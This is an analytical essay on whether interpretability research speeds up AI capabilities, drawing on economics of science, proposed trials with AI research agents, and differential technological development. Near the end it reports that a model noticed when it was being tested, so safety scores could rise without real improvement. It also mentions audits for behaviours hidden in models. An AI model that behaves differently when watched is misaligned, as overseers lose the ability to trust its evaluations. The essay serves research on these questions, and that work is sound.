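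Azoulay and colleagues studied the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. If luck decides these cases, a research area should win about half of its applications near the cutoff. The difference between the money it receives and the money it would expect at that rate is a windfall, which can be positive or negative. In a simplified example, two areas of cancer research each have five applications near the cutoff, worth $2 million apiece, so each area expects $5 million. One wins two grants and gets $4 million, while the other wins three and gets $6 million. If areas with positive windfalls later produce more patents than areas with negative ones, the money is the likely reason.

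The team sorted 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 combinations of disease, subject and year. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The standard error was 1.37, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0 to 5.3. An ordinary correlation, which didn't use the windfalls, gave 3.6. It may therefore have overstated the effect by about a third, though the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

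The count includes every private patent in the same area of research, whether or not it cited NIH-funded work. This addresses part of the counterfactual, because the total would not have risen if companies had simply dropped research that the government was now paying for. Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether the windfalls looked like luck, and found that a windfall in one year didn't predict an area's funding in the year before or after. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so anyone who looked for effects only within the original topic would have missed them.

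The US Department of Energy gives grants to small companies, and some states automatically add money of their own. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, compared technologies that received the same federal support but different amounts from the states. For every patent the grant recipients produced, others who benefited from their work produced three more. About 60% of this additional benefit was within the United States, and much of it was in quite different technologies.

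These companies were mostly developing products, so the result is weak evidence about understanding-oriented research. The method is still useful because it doesn't need citations. Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of grant announcements with the wording of patents, then counted all later patents in the matching technology classes. The estimates depend on how close a match must be, which researchers have to decide. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes an earlier version of the work, reports that an additional US patent cost $2.3 million under the strictest definition and $0.3 million under the loosest. For each extra patent by a grant recipient, other firms produced 0.5 extra patents under the strictest definition and 2.5 under the loosest. Researchers studying AI would likewise have to decide which new methods belong to the topic of a finding, and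 should report results for several definitions.

In that earlier version, firms in states without a grant recipient produced 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents for each patent a recipient produced, perhaps because they gave up competing. The national total still rose, but counting only the recipients and their neighbours would have exaggerated the gain.

### Opening and closing access

Much of the dispute about interpretability research is over whether to publish it, so changes in access are at least as relevant as changes in funding. For example, DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and restricted what academics could do with the animals. In the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the NIH that gave academics free licences.

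*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked the use of each kind of mouse through citations to the paper that first described it, which later users normally cite. The study followed citations to 130 papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice and 2,041 papers on other mice. Most of the comparison papers described "knock-out" mice. The University of Utah had also patented these mice but did not enforce the patent. After the agreements, citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others, with an increase of 22% in the first three years and 43% later.

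Economists call this comparison of changes difference-in-differences, and Ochiai and Matsuo used it to study interpretability. The method requires parallel trends, which are plausible for the mouse papers because the Cre-lox and Onco papers had attracted citations at about the same rate as the knock-out papers until the agreements. The mouse researchers also didn't choose the change in their access, which came from a deal between DuPont and the NIH.

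The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), reports that the agreements brought in new researchers and more varied lines of research without reducing the creation of new mice. Papers citing a given mouse usually introduce fewer new keywords each year as they go over the same ground, but a chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that new keywords proliferated for the Cre-lox and Onco mice once access improved. This is evidence that open tools lead to more research, but not that they lead to more technology, because 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution and the team didn't study industry.

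The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimates that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. It then compares scientists in fields that had depended on the best research from the other camp with those in fields that had depended on research from home. American biochemists, in the first group, became about 30% less productive relative to American biologists, in the second.

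Iaria and colleagues checked whether effects of the war other than disrupted mail could explain the result. It held when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and when they allowed for separate changes over time in each field within each camp. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research hadn't died at a higher rate. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research didn't fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the newer work. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy on principle, they would have stopped citing the older papers too.

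The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. If AI research works similarly, a study of average papers and average engineers will miss most of the effect.

Iaria and colleagues also found an effect on technology. They searched 2.5 million US patents for new words that scientists had introduced in paper titles. "Magnetron" appeared 9,638 times and "electroencephalogram" seven times. Scientists who had lost access to the best foreign research introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents. An analyst could search model reports and code for terms such as "attention sink" in the same way, though engineers sometimes borrow a name for something they already had.

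### Findings or people

So far the evidence favours those who worry that research aimed at understanding AI speeds up capabilities, since more research, or easier access to it, usually led to more follow-on work. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) separated the papers, PhD graduates and patented inventions that universities produce, and reached a different conclusion.

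The study covered American companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015. Federal agencies' research budgets depend partly on which politicians sit on the congressional subcommittees that set them. A change in one agency's budget affects some companies more than others, because companies work in different scientific fields and agencies fund different fields. The researchers used the part of the budgets that the subcommittees' political make-up predicted, which should be unrelated to how promising the science was.

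| One standard deviation more of | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant university papers | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

Companies did more research when universities trained more relevant scientists. They did less when universities patented more inventions, probably because start-ups used those inventions to compete with existing companies. Published knowledge alone had almost no effect on how much research companies did.

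This conflicts less with the NIH result than it seems to. Arora and colleagues studied only established companies, while the NIH study also counted patents by small ones. Arora and colleagues found that public knowledge encouraged corporate research somewhat in the life sciences, though they warn against generalising from that field. NIH grants also pay for training, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra patents may have come from researchers who trained on a grant and then took jobs in industry. The 2.7 patents are therefore the effect of everything the $10 million paid for, and nobody knows how much of that effect came from the published findings.

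The largest estimates in this literature come from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which used sudden changes in research funding at five federal agencies to estimate a return of 140% to 210% on non-defence research. It attributes a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to government-funded research. These figures, too, could be right even if companies rarely learned anything from reading a paper.

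If AI resembles the industries that Arora and colleagues studied, keeping interpretability papers secret would do little to slow progress in capabilities, but training interpretability researchers who later join AI companies could speed up that progress. AI may differ somewhat, because its engineers read preprints and can try an idea within days. Large AI companies also do their own basic research, which Arora and colleagues note as an exception to the general trend, so they are better able to use other people's findings.

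Companies can benefit from outside research that builds on their own papers. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) studied papers that American companies published between 1990 and 2012. The companies' own patents cited only 7% of these papers directly. For another 33%, the company's patents cited outside research that built on the paper. For example, after two IBM researchers discovered a new kind of superconductor in 1986, 16 IBM patents cited their paper and 563 more cited work that followed from it.

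Good findings attract both outside researchers and further investment by the company, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. Shvadron addressed this by using the way journals group papers into issues, which is close to random. When a paper shared an issue with work by famous authors, more people came across it, and it attracted more follow-on research for reasons unrelated to its quality. Companies whose papers gained follow-on research this way later invested more in science, patented more successfully and kept more of their researchers. These effects were larger in new fields and for companies that already had related patents and research.

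This suggests that an AI company could publish an interpretability finding, let academics extend it for free, and then build on the results. Shvadron also found signs that outside interest helps managers decide which internal projects to fund, which would speed up a company's work without leaving a trace in its designs. But the journal method won't work for AI, where people mostly read papers online and one at a time. Conference poster sessions might offer a substitute, if the organisers place some posters next to a famous author's by chance.

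### An event study for AI

To apply these designs to AI, an analyst needs an event that changed understanding-oriented research on some topics much more than on others. An event study then follows both groups of topics over time:

Y(i,t) = αᵢ + γₜ + Σ βₖ × Eᵢ × [t = T + k] + ε(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the outcome for topic i in quarter t, such as the number of new methods per 1,000 papers that developers of leading open models later adopted. αᵢ is the topic's usual level, γₜ is the change shared by all topics in that quarter, and ε is noise. Eᵢ is the topic's exposure to the event, which the analyst has to measure from data that predate the event. T is the quarter of the event, and the square bracket equals 1 when t is k quarters after T and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out k = −1, so each βₖ measures how much the gap between exposed topics and the others differs from the gap in the quarter before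 the event.

The values of βₖ before the event should be close to zero. If they were already rising, the exposed topics were probably becoming more promising anyway. The values after the event help to distinguish new methods from methods that merely arrived sooner. If the event only brought methods forward by a year, βₖ would be positive at first and then negative, because the exposed topics would already have made some of their later discoveries. The effect on mouse research kept growing, which doesn't look like the result of the same work being done sooner.

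The estimate excludes the effect of any discovery that helps every topic equally, such as scaling laws, because that effect becomes part of γₜ. Partial spillovers make the estimate too low. If an event adds six methods in exposed topics and three in the others, the analyst will report an effect of three.

### Candidate events and their weaknesses

**Open model suites.** In 2023 the nonprofit EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with saved copies from throughout their training. This let researchers outside the big companies study how abilities such as induction develop. Topics that need these saved copies stood to gain more from the release than topics that need only a finished model. The release resembles the change in access to mice, but engineers can also use the models to test new methods, so it might lead to better methods without any new understanding. Interest in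 language models was also rising fast at the time, and EleutherAI designed Pythia for questions that researchers already wanted to ask.

Engineers have less direct use for interpretability tools, so the release of one makes a cleaner natural experiment. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of small networks that break down the internal values of its Gemma 2 models into parts that are easier to interpret. An analyst could compare research groups that already worked with Gemma models with groups that used other open models, much as Iaria and colleagues compared scientists by their earlier reliance on foreign research. The main threat to this comparison is spillover, because a finding about one transformer often applies to others, and any group can switch to Gemma. Other developers may also release similar tools within months, which would leave little time to observe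 a difference.

**Limits on company publication.** OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture and training method. When a company stops publishing, the topics that relied most on its papers are the most exposed. But companies choose what to withhold, and they have most reason to withhold findings on topics where they expect rapid progress. Such limits usually cover engineering as well as understanding, so a slowdown wouldn't show which of the two mattered. They also hide the company's own new methods, which makes progress seem to slow down even if it hasn't. Counting only methods in other developers' open models avoids mistaking this secrecy for a slowdown. The analyst should also check that citations to the company's older papers haven't fallen, as citations to pre-war research didn't, and find out how many of its researchers took their knowledge to other companies.

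**Abrupt funding changes.** When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a charitable fund that had promised money to AI safety researchers. The researchers lost the money for reasons unrelated to their work. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which makes the effect of the lost funding harder to isolate. γₜ removes the part of ChatGPT's effect that all topics shared, but ChatGPT surely changed interest in some topics more than others. Other funders may also have replaced some of the lost grants.

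A better way to estimate the effects of funding would be to copy the NIH study. A funder that scores applications could compare research areas whose applications happened to score just above the funding cutoff with areas whose applications happened to score just below it. The funder would need to apply the cutoff strictly, because staff who can fund a favourite that scored just below it will also fund the most promising topics that scored there. The method would also need many more applications than most funders of AI safety research receive.

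### How much data a study would need

The numbers in this example are invented. Before an open release, developers adopt 10 methods per 1,000 papers both in exposed topics and in other topics. Afterwards they adopt 16 per 1,000 in exposed topics and 13 per 1,000 in the others. The estimated effect is

(16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3

additional methods per 1,000 papers. Suppose there are 1,000 papers in each of the four groups. For rare events that happen independently, the variance of a count is roughly equal to the count itself, and the variances add up:

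standard error = √(10 + 16 + 10 + 13) = √49 = 7

The 95% range for the effect is therefore about −11 to 17. The top of that range would mean that the release more than doubled the rate of new methods in exposed topics, and the bottom would mean that it nearly eliminated them. The result therefore does not show that the release had no effect. If each of the three additional methods gave a 1.2-fold gain in efficiency, the gains multiplied fully, and nobody else would have found the methods, the combined gain would equal about 110 days of progress at a rate of sixfold a year.

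For an estimate of 3 to reach conventional significance, the standard error has to fall from 7 to about 1.53. The standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so this takes (7/1.53)² ≈ 21 times as much data. A study that large would still have only a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 3, because half of the possible estimates would fall below 3.

| Papers in each of the four groups | Standard error | Chance of a significant result if the true effect is 3 |
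|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 16% |
| 21,000 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 43,000 | 1.1 | 80% |

The third row requires 84,000 papers in total, while Mosbach and colleagues had about 7,000 with a known track. Papers on the same topic also tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the number needed. With 100 papers per topic and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about two, so the study needs about twice as many papers.

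Small studies that do find a significant effect will exaggerate it or get its sign wrong. With 1,000 papers in each group, an estimate must be at least 13.7 to count as significantly positive, which is more than four times the true effect. About one in eight of the significant results would have the wrong sign. If journals and forums mostly share significant results, readers will greatly overestimate how much interpretability speeds up AI, or occasionally believe that it slows AI down.

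The release in the example raised the rate from 13 to 16, or by 23%, almost the same as the increase in citations to the mouse papers in the first three years. Murray and colleagues could detect that increase with 130 affected papers because the average mouse paper received 19 citations a year. Developers adopt very few methods, so an AI study would do better to start by measuring something more common, such as how often engineers' papers use a finding from an exposed topic, with human readers checking a sample of the uses. The analyst would then have to estimate separately, again from ablations and traced cases, how many of those uses lead to better models.

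## Experiments that withhold findings from researchers or AI agents

Researchers could run a randomised trial without waiting for an outside event. They would give some engineering teams a set of findings from research that aims to understand AI, give others engineering papers or nothing, and compare how much each team improves a model with the same compute. They could do the same with copies of an AI agent, a language model that writes code, runs experiments and acts on the results by itself. Because the findings are assigned at random, a topic's popularity couldn't explain a difference between the groups. No published experiment has done this. The closest ones withheld other kinds of information or measured something other than how much a model improved.

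### A trial with software developers

The best template for these experiments is a trial of AI tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first matters because developers could otherwise have split AI-assisted work into smaller tasks and appeared to finish more of them.

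The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experienced engineers can misjudge the direction of an effect on their own work, so the opinions that Mosbach and colleagues collected about interpretability's effect on a whole field deserve little weight.

The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reports a follow-up with 57 developers in which returning participants were about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considers this estimate unreliable because some developers refused to take part and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

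This problem would be worse in a trial of research findings, since engineers can't forget papers they have read. One solution is to randomise early access. A laboratory could, for example, send its new findings to a random half of a group of volunteer teams six months before publishing them. But such a trial would need many teams. Copies of an AI agent are more practical because they start with identical knowledge and don't drop out.

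### The nearest evidence from AI agents

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent work for about ten weeks on an unusual image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. About four-fifths of this gain came from the first change the agent kept, which added a standard type of layer to each block. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute roughly two-thirds of the remaining 5.51 percentage points to settings the agent tuned before it could search the research literature, and a quarter to code changes drawn from the literature afterwards. However, their detailed breakdown attributes only 2.58 points (47%) to training settings, and the share reaches about two-thirds only if architecture changes from the same period are included.

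These shares may understate how useful the literature was, because the easy gains came first. The agent gained about 0.035 points per experiment in the last 29 experiments before it had access to papers, and about 0.071 in the next 21. But when it got the papers, it also got permission to edit code and a new brief encouraging novel mechanisms. With only one run and no control, nobody can tell which change helped. The agent mostly borrowed designs from the papers, such as a different activation function, rather than explanations of how networks work.

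In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on six tasks, with and without a collection of reference papers and code, for up to 24 hours on one GPU (a chip used to train AI models). The references improved the result in 20 of the 36 comparisons, worsened it in 15 and made no difference in one. If the references had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

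This is weak evidence that papers don't help, because the agents opened only 5.4% of the references and had internet access in both conditions. The results varied by task. With references, five of the six agents did better at classifying items in a network, but four did worse on one of the forecasting tasks. With only one run per condition, either difference could be due to chance.

*Idea2Plan* (2025) reports that giving models three foundational papers modestly improved the research plans of most models. The largest gains were in the introduction and literature sections, and a better literature section doesn't make a model train faster.

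Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, varied the form of the information. They used a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, in which people had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, an agent started from one record-holding program and tried to match the next record. The score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered:

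score = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the improvement on average. With pseudocode, an outline of the new program, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%. With a short paper describing the same improvement, it recovered only 12% to 25%, depending on how it searched for solutions. The best combination of hints raised recovery to 46%. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it wrote faulty code when attempting the more complex changes.

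If agents get less from a paper than from pseudocode, they may get even less from an explanation that leaves them to work out the design. But these models date from early 2025, and much of their difficulty was in writing working code. Current agents are far better programmers, so the gap between how much pseudocode and prose help them may have shrunk.

Two experiments at Amazon found clearer benefits. In *ATTUNE*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that speeds up training runs, then withheld the lessons it had from earlier tuning. With the same number of GPU-hours, the average gain in training speed fell from 88.0% to 66.9% on one model and from 49.4% to 42.9% on another. The lessons therefore made training about 13% faster on the first model and 5% faster on the second. They are engineering knowledge, such as which settings help and when.

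Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had a language model choose 24 experiments from a stream of candidates for improving a small model. When the language model was given 244 records of earlier experiments on the same small model, the best improvement it found was on average 15.8% larger than without them. With records from four other research set-ups, the improvement was 11.6% larger. Knowledge can therefore carry over from one model to another, as it must for general findings to be useful. But the records list what somebody changed and what happened, without explaining why.

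Experiments with interpretability tools have measured how well agents understand a model, but not whether they can improve it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much a tool improves an agent's predictions of a model's behaviour. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents looked for behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Tools that read internal values raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. The best tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did better. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles, a recent tool for reading a model's internal values, have not clearly helped such agents. A tool that hardly helps an agent understand a model seems unlikely to help it build a better one, but nobody has tested this directly.

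### A trial that would test the claim

In a direct trial, every run would give the same agent the same well-tuned training program, the same compute and 20 documents. The documents would depend on the arm:

- **Understanding:** understanding-oriented findings from recent months.
- **Engineering:** new methods from the same months.
- **Records:** the raw results behind the understanding documents, without the interpretation.
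- **Placebo:** papers of similar length on an unrelated subject, because long documents can distract an agent even if they are useless.

A fifth arm could test interpretability software, with the compute needed to run it coming out of the same budget.

The organisers should draw a new random set of documents for each run, using labels from the protocol described earlier. If every run used the same 20 findings, the result would apply only to those findings. Each run also needs its own workspace. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used this precaution when testing whether agents learn from earlier tasks, so that only the written lessons could carry over.

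The outcome should be the compute-equivalent gain of the agent's best program over the one it started with. People who don't know which arm a program came from should retrain it several times from different random starts and measure the loss on text the agent never had access to. *AutoScientists* (2026) also confirms each improvement over several random starts, to rule out luck.

The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the gain, and δ is the logarithm of the smallest effect worth detecting, an 80% chance of detecting that effect requires

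n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

runs in each arm. Suppose a pilot finds s = 0.15 and the smallest effect of interest is 5%, worth about ten days when methods improve sixfold a year. Then δ = ln 1.05, and n is about 150. Four arms need 600 runs. At 150 GPU-hours each, that is 90,000 GPU-hours, about half of what Wang and colleagues' collection of experiments took.

Before the first run, the organisers should publish the rules for interpreting the results. The range in the table is the 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains.

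| Comparison | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and placebo (marginal claim) | The whole range is above 0 | The whole range is below 5% |
| Understanding and engineering (comparative claim) | The whole range is above 0 | The whole range is below 0 |
| Understanding and records (value of the explanation) | The whole range is above 0 | The whole range is below 5% |

If a range lies entirely between 0 and 5%, the effect is real but too small to matter. A range that meets neither condition is inconclusive. The comparison with engineering is fair only if the two sets of documents took similar amounts of work to produce, since the comparative claim is about researcher-years.

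A few extra runs should receive a description of an unpublished improvement already known to work. If these runs do no better than the placebo runs, the agents aren't using what they read, and a null result in the other arms would be very weak evidence that the findings given to those arms don't help. Yang and colleagues' experiment had no such check.

The placebo runs could also help estimate d, the delay before somebody else makes the same finding. Raters can search the agents' logs for when an agent first states or uses a withheld finding. This measures the delay in GPU-hours of search, which are hard to convert into months, but nobody can observe the delay outside a trial.

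Successful runs will produce better training methods. Organisers who worry about speeding up AI could publish the size of the gains and keep the programs private.

### What can go wrong

Withholding a paper achieves little if the agent's language model was trained on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been trained on some of the winning programs. Such contamination usually makes the measured effect too small. If the model's training covered 70% of the findings, and all of them are equally useful, the experiment will measure a true gain of 10% as about 3%.

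Experimenters can withhold findings from an AI agent by choosing ones newer than its training data and turning off its internet access. *Idea2Plan* includes a test built from 100 conference papers that were not public before the model's knowledge cutoff. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses research that was still unpublished when the agents worked on it. Experimenters can also quiz the model about each finding beforehand and drop any it already knows.

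A trial that uses only new findings estimates the value of the latest research to an agent that already knows everything older, which is close to the marginal claim. It provides no evidence about how much of past progress came from induction heads or scaling laws. New information can also be harder to use. When Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini the documentation for a software tool that may have been newer than its training data, the share of the speed-up it recovered fell from 10% to 6%.

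On short tasks, tuning tends to help more than insight. In *AutoScientists*, each training run lasts 300 seconds, and some of the accepted improvements just fit more training steps into that time. A weak starting program has a similar effect, because an agent can improve it a lot with standard techniques, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did with its first change. The trial should therefore start from a program that engineers have optimised, and continue until the placebo runs have nearly stopped improving. If understanding helps mainly after the obvious ideas run out, the gap between the arms will widen late in the trial.

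As with ablations, results from small models may not hold at scale. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points. With a larger model and harder images, mixup raised it by 0.77 points. In a marketing test by Paper Lantern (2026), which sells a paper-search tool, the tool's advantage grew from under 1% after five minutes of training to 3.2% after two hours, but this was a single comparison. Retraining the best programs at three or more model sizes would show whether the difference between the arms grows with compute.

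Agents may also use ideas differently from people. About 45% of the methods that Yang and colleagues' agents designed matched an existing human design in every major component. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) finds that agents' ideas stay closer to the papers they start from than human researchers' ideas do. Searching for more literature reduces this gap but doesn't change the overall pattern. Agents might therefore miss a distant implication that a person would notice, so the trial could underestimate the effect on people. It could also overestimate the effect, because agents can read every document they receive, which busy engineers rarely do.

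Results for agents would matter even if they didn't apply to people, because agents already do some of the engineering that the findings might speed up. Amazon, for example, uses ATTUNE to tune the training of models for its advertising business. But agents are improving quickly, and later ones may be able to use explanations that current ones can't. The organisers would have to repeat the trial with new models before concluding that understanding-oriented findings don't help agents.

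## Comparing the speed-up with the gain in safety

Suppose a trial showed that a piece of interpretability research brought stronger models forward by two months. Before deciding whether anyone should do or publish such work, many people in the dispute would want to know whether, and by how much, it also brought safety methods forward. If safety methods arrived four months sooner, these people would probably accept the speed-up.

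### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this way of thinking "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, turn the idea into a principle for funders and regulators, and point to how governments have favoured low-emission technologies.

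For AI, the comparison comes down to two dates. Let T_C be the date when AI becomes dangerous unless good safety methods exist, and T_S the date when those methods are ready. The safety margin is T_C − T_S. If a finding brings the dangerous capability forward by a months and the safety methods forward by s months, the new margin is

(T_C − a) − (T_S − s) = (T_C − T_S) + (s − a)

so the margin grows if s > a. If the two are equal, nothing changes, which matches Bostrom's view that advances which help offence and defence equally are generally neutral for security. The rule about rediscovery applies to both sides. If somebody else would soon have made the same finding, both s and a are small.

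People can easily overestimate s. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares rejects the common defence that a project advances safety more than capabilities. He imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, safety is ready a year before it arrives. Suppose a project completes all 900 of the shareable years but brings advanced AI forward by two years. Advanced AI then arrives a year before safety is ready. The project did 90% of the safety research, but s is zero because the four remaining lines of work still take 25 years.

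People also care about things other than the margin. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from the benefit of having more time, during which other efforts to reduce risk can continue. One commenter on Soares's note cared most about the final stretch, from when people understand the basic shape of advanced AI to when it becomes strongly superhuman, and guessed that each doubling of that stretch might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. On this view, losing two months from the final stretch is much worse than losing two months earlier.

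A deeper problem is deciding what counts as protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. He also cites missile shields, which look defensive but could tempt their owners to strike first. He recommends that several independent evaluators regularly reassess whether a line of work reduces risk. Independent evaluation seems particularly sensible for interpretability, since the people who know a finding best are usually the researchers who made it and want to publish it.

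### Which safety benchmarks track general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They took 26 language models trained for conversation and collected their scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then combined the results:

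capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. The combined score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. A model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and one of the largest scored 4.85.

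They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are the same, and −100% means that one reverses the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82% |
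| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the top three safety benchmarks track general capability at least as well as an ordinary capabilities test does. Ren and colleagues found this kind of overlap in around half of the safety benchmarks. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

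They also found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would overlap. People defend all tests of robustness to attack on similar grounds. Yet an older test built from deliberately confusing sentences had a correlation of 81.5%, while three tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) had correlations between −28% and −43%.

With only 26 models, the individual correlations are rough. A measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −10% to 65%, and models from the same family aren't independent, which widens the range further. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, so Discrim-Eval could fall on either side of that threshold. The correlations for TruthfulQA and WMDP are far enough from 40% that the uncertainty hardly affects their classification.

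### From benchmarks to single findings

These correlations show that more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks, not that half of safety research is really capabilities research. The dispute about interpretability is about the reverse, whether safety work makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their study has no direct evidence about interpretability.

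A benchmark can be useless for comparing models and still be good for testing an intervention. One of their own examples, the Brier score, shows this. It measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, but it also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%. Yet an engineer comparing two ways of adjusting a single model's confidence can use it safely, because the model's accuracy may hardly change.

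An analyst could adapt the method by applying a technique to one model and measuring both changes. Let ΔC be the change in the capabilities score and ΔS the change in the safety score. From the comparison across models, the analyst also estimates b, the number of safety points that usually come with one extra point of capability. If capability normally rises by r points a year, and safety scores rise only because of it, then

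s − a = ΔS/(b × r) − ΔC/r = (ΔS − b × ΔC)/(b × r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique adds 10 points of safety and 0.5 points of capability. Capability normally grows by 3 points a year (r = 3), and each point of capability normally brings 4 points of safety (b = 4), so safety normally improves by 12 points a year. The technique therefore advances safety by ten months (s) and capability by two months (a), and the margin grows by eight months. Measured in points, the capability gain alone would have produced 2 of the 10 safety points, and the technique adds the other 8 to the margin.

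The conversion works only if b is positive. For jailbreaks and sycophancy, b is around zero or negative, so waiting for more capable models would never produce the same gain. The conversion therefore fails on the problems where safety research is most needed, and Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on problems that larger models won't solve. For these, the analyst would need another measure, such as how much dedicated safety research raises the score each year among equally capable models.

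Testing one model also misses influence on later research. The study of induction heads made no existing model more capable, so ΔC would have been zero, but the finding later helped to shape H3. The test can show only whether a safety technique improves the tested model, so detecting its influence on later research requires the tracing methods described earlier.

Evidence since 2024 shows another weakness in that models can recognise when they are being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared to show none, but it was also much better than earlier models at noticing that it was being tested. If that ability grows with capability, safety scores can rise even if behaviour outside tests does not improve, which makes both ΔS and b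 unreliable.

Interpretability helped to fix this problem. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal values on prompts about being in a test and its values on prompts about talking to a real user, then used that difference to make the model act as though nobody was testing it. Nobody has measured s or a for this example, but it is a good candidate for a finding with s > a because it restored a safety test and has no obvious use in making a model stronger.

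### Whether to publish

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan applied much the same comparison to publishing. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, they argue that the decision depends mainly on how easily a finding advances alignment relative to capabilities, and that there is no general answer. They recommend widely publishing work that has little potential to advance capabilities, and showing work with more potential to a few trusted people and organisations first.

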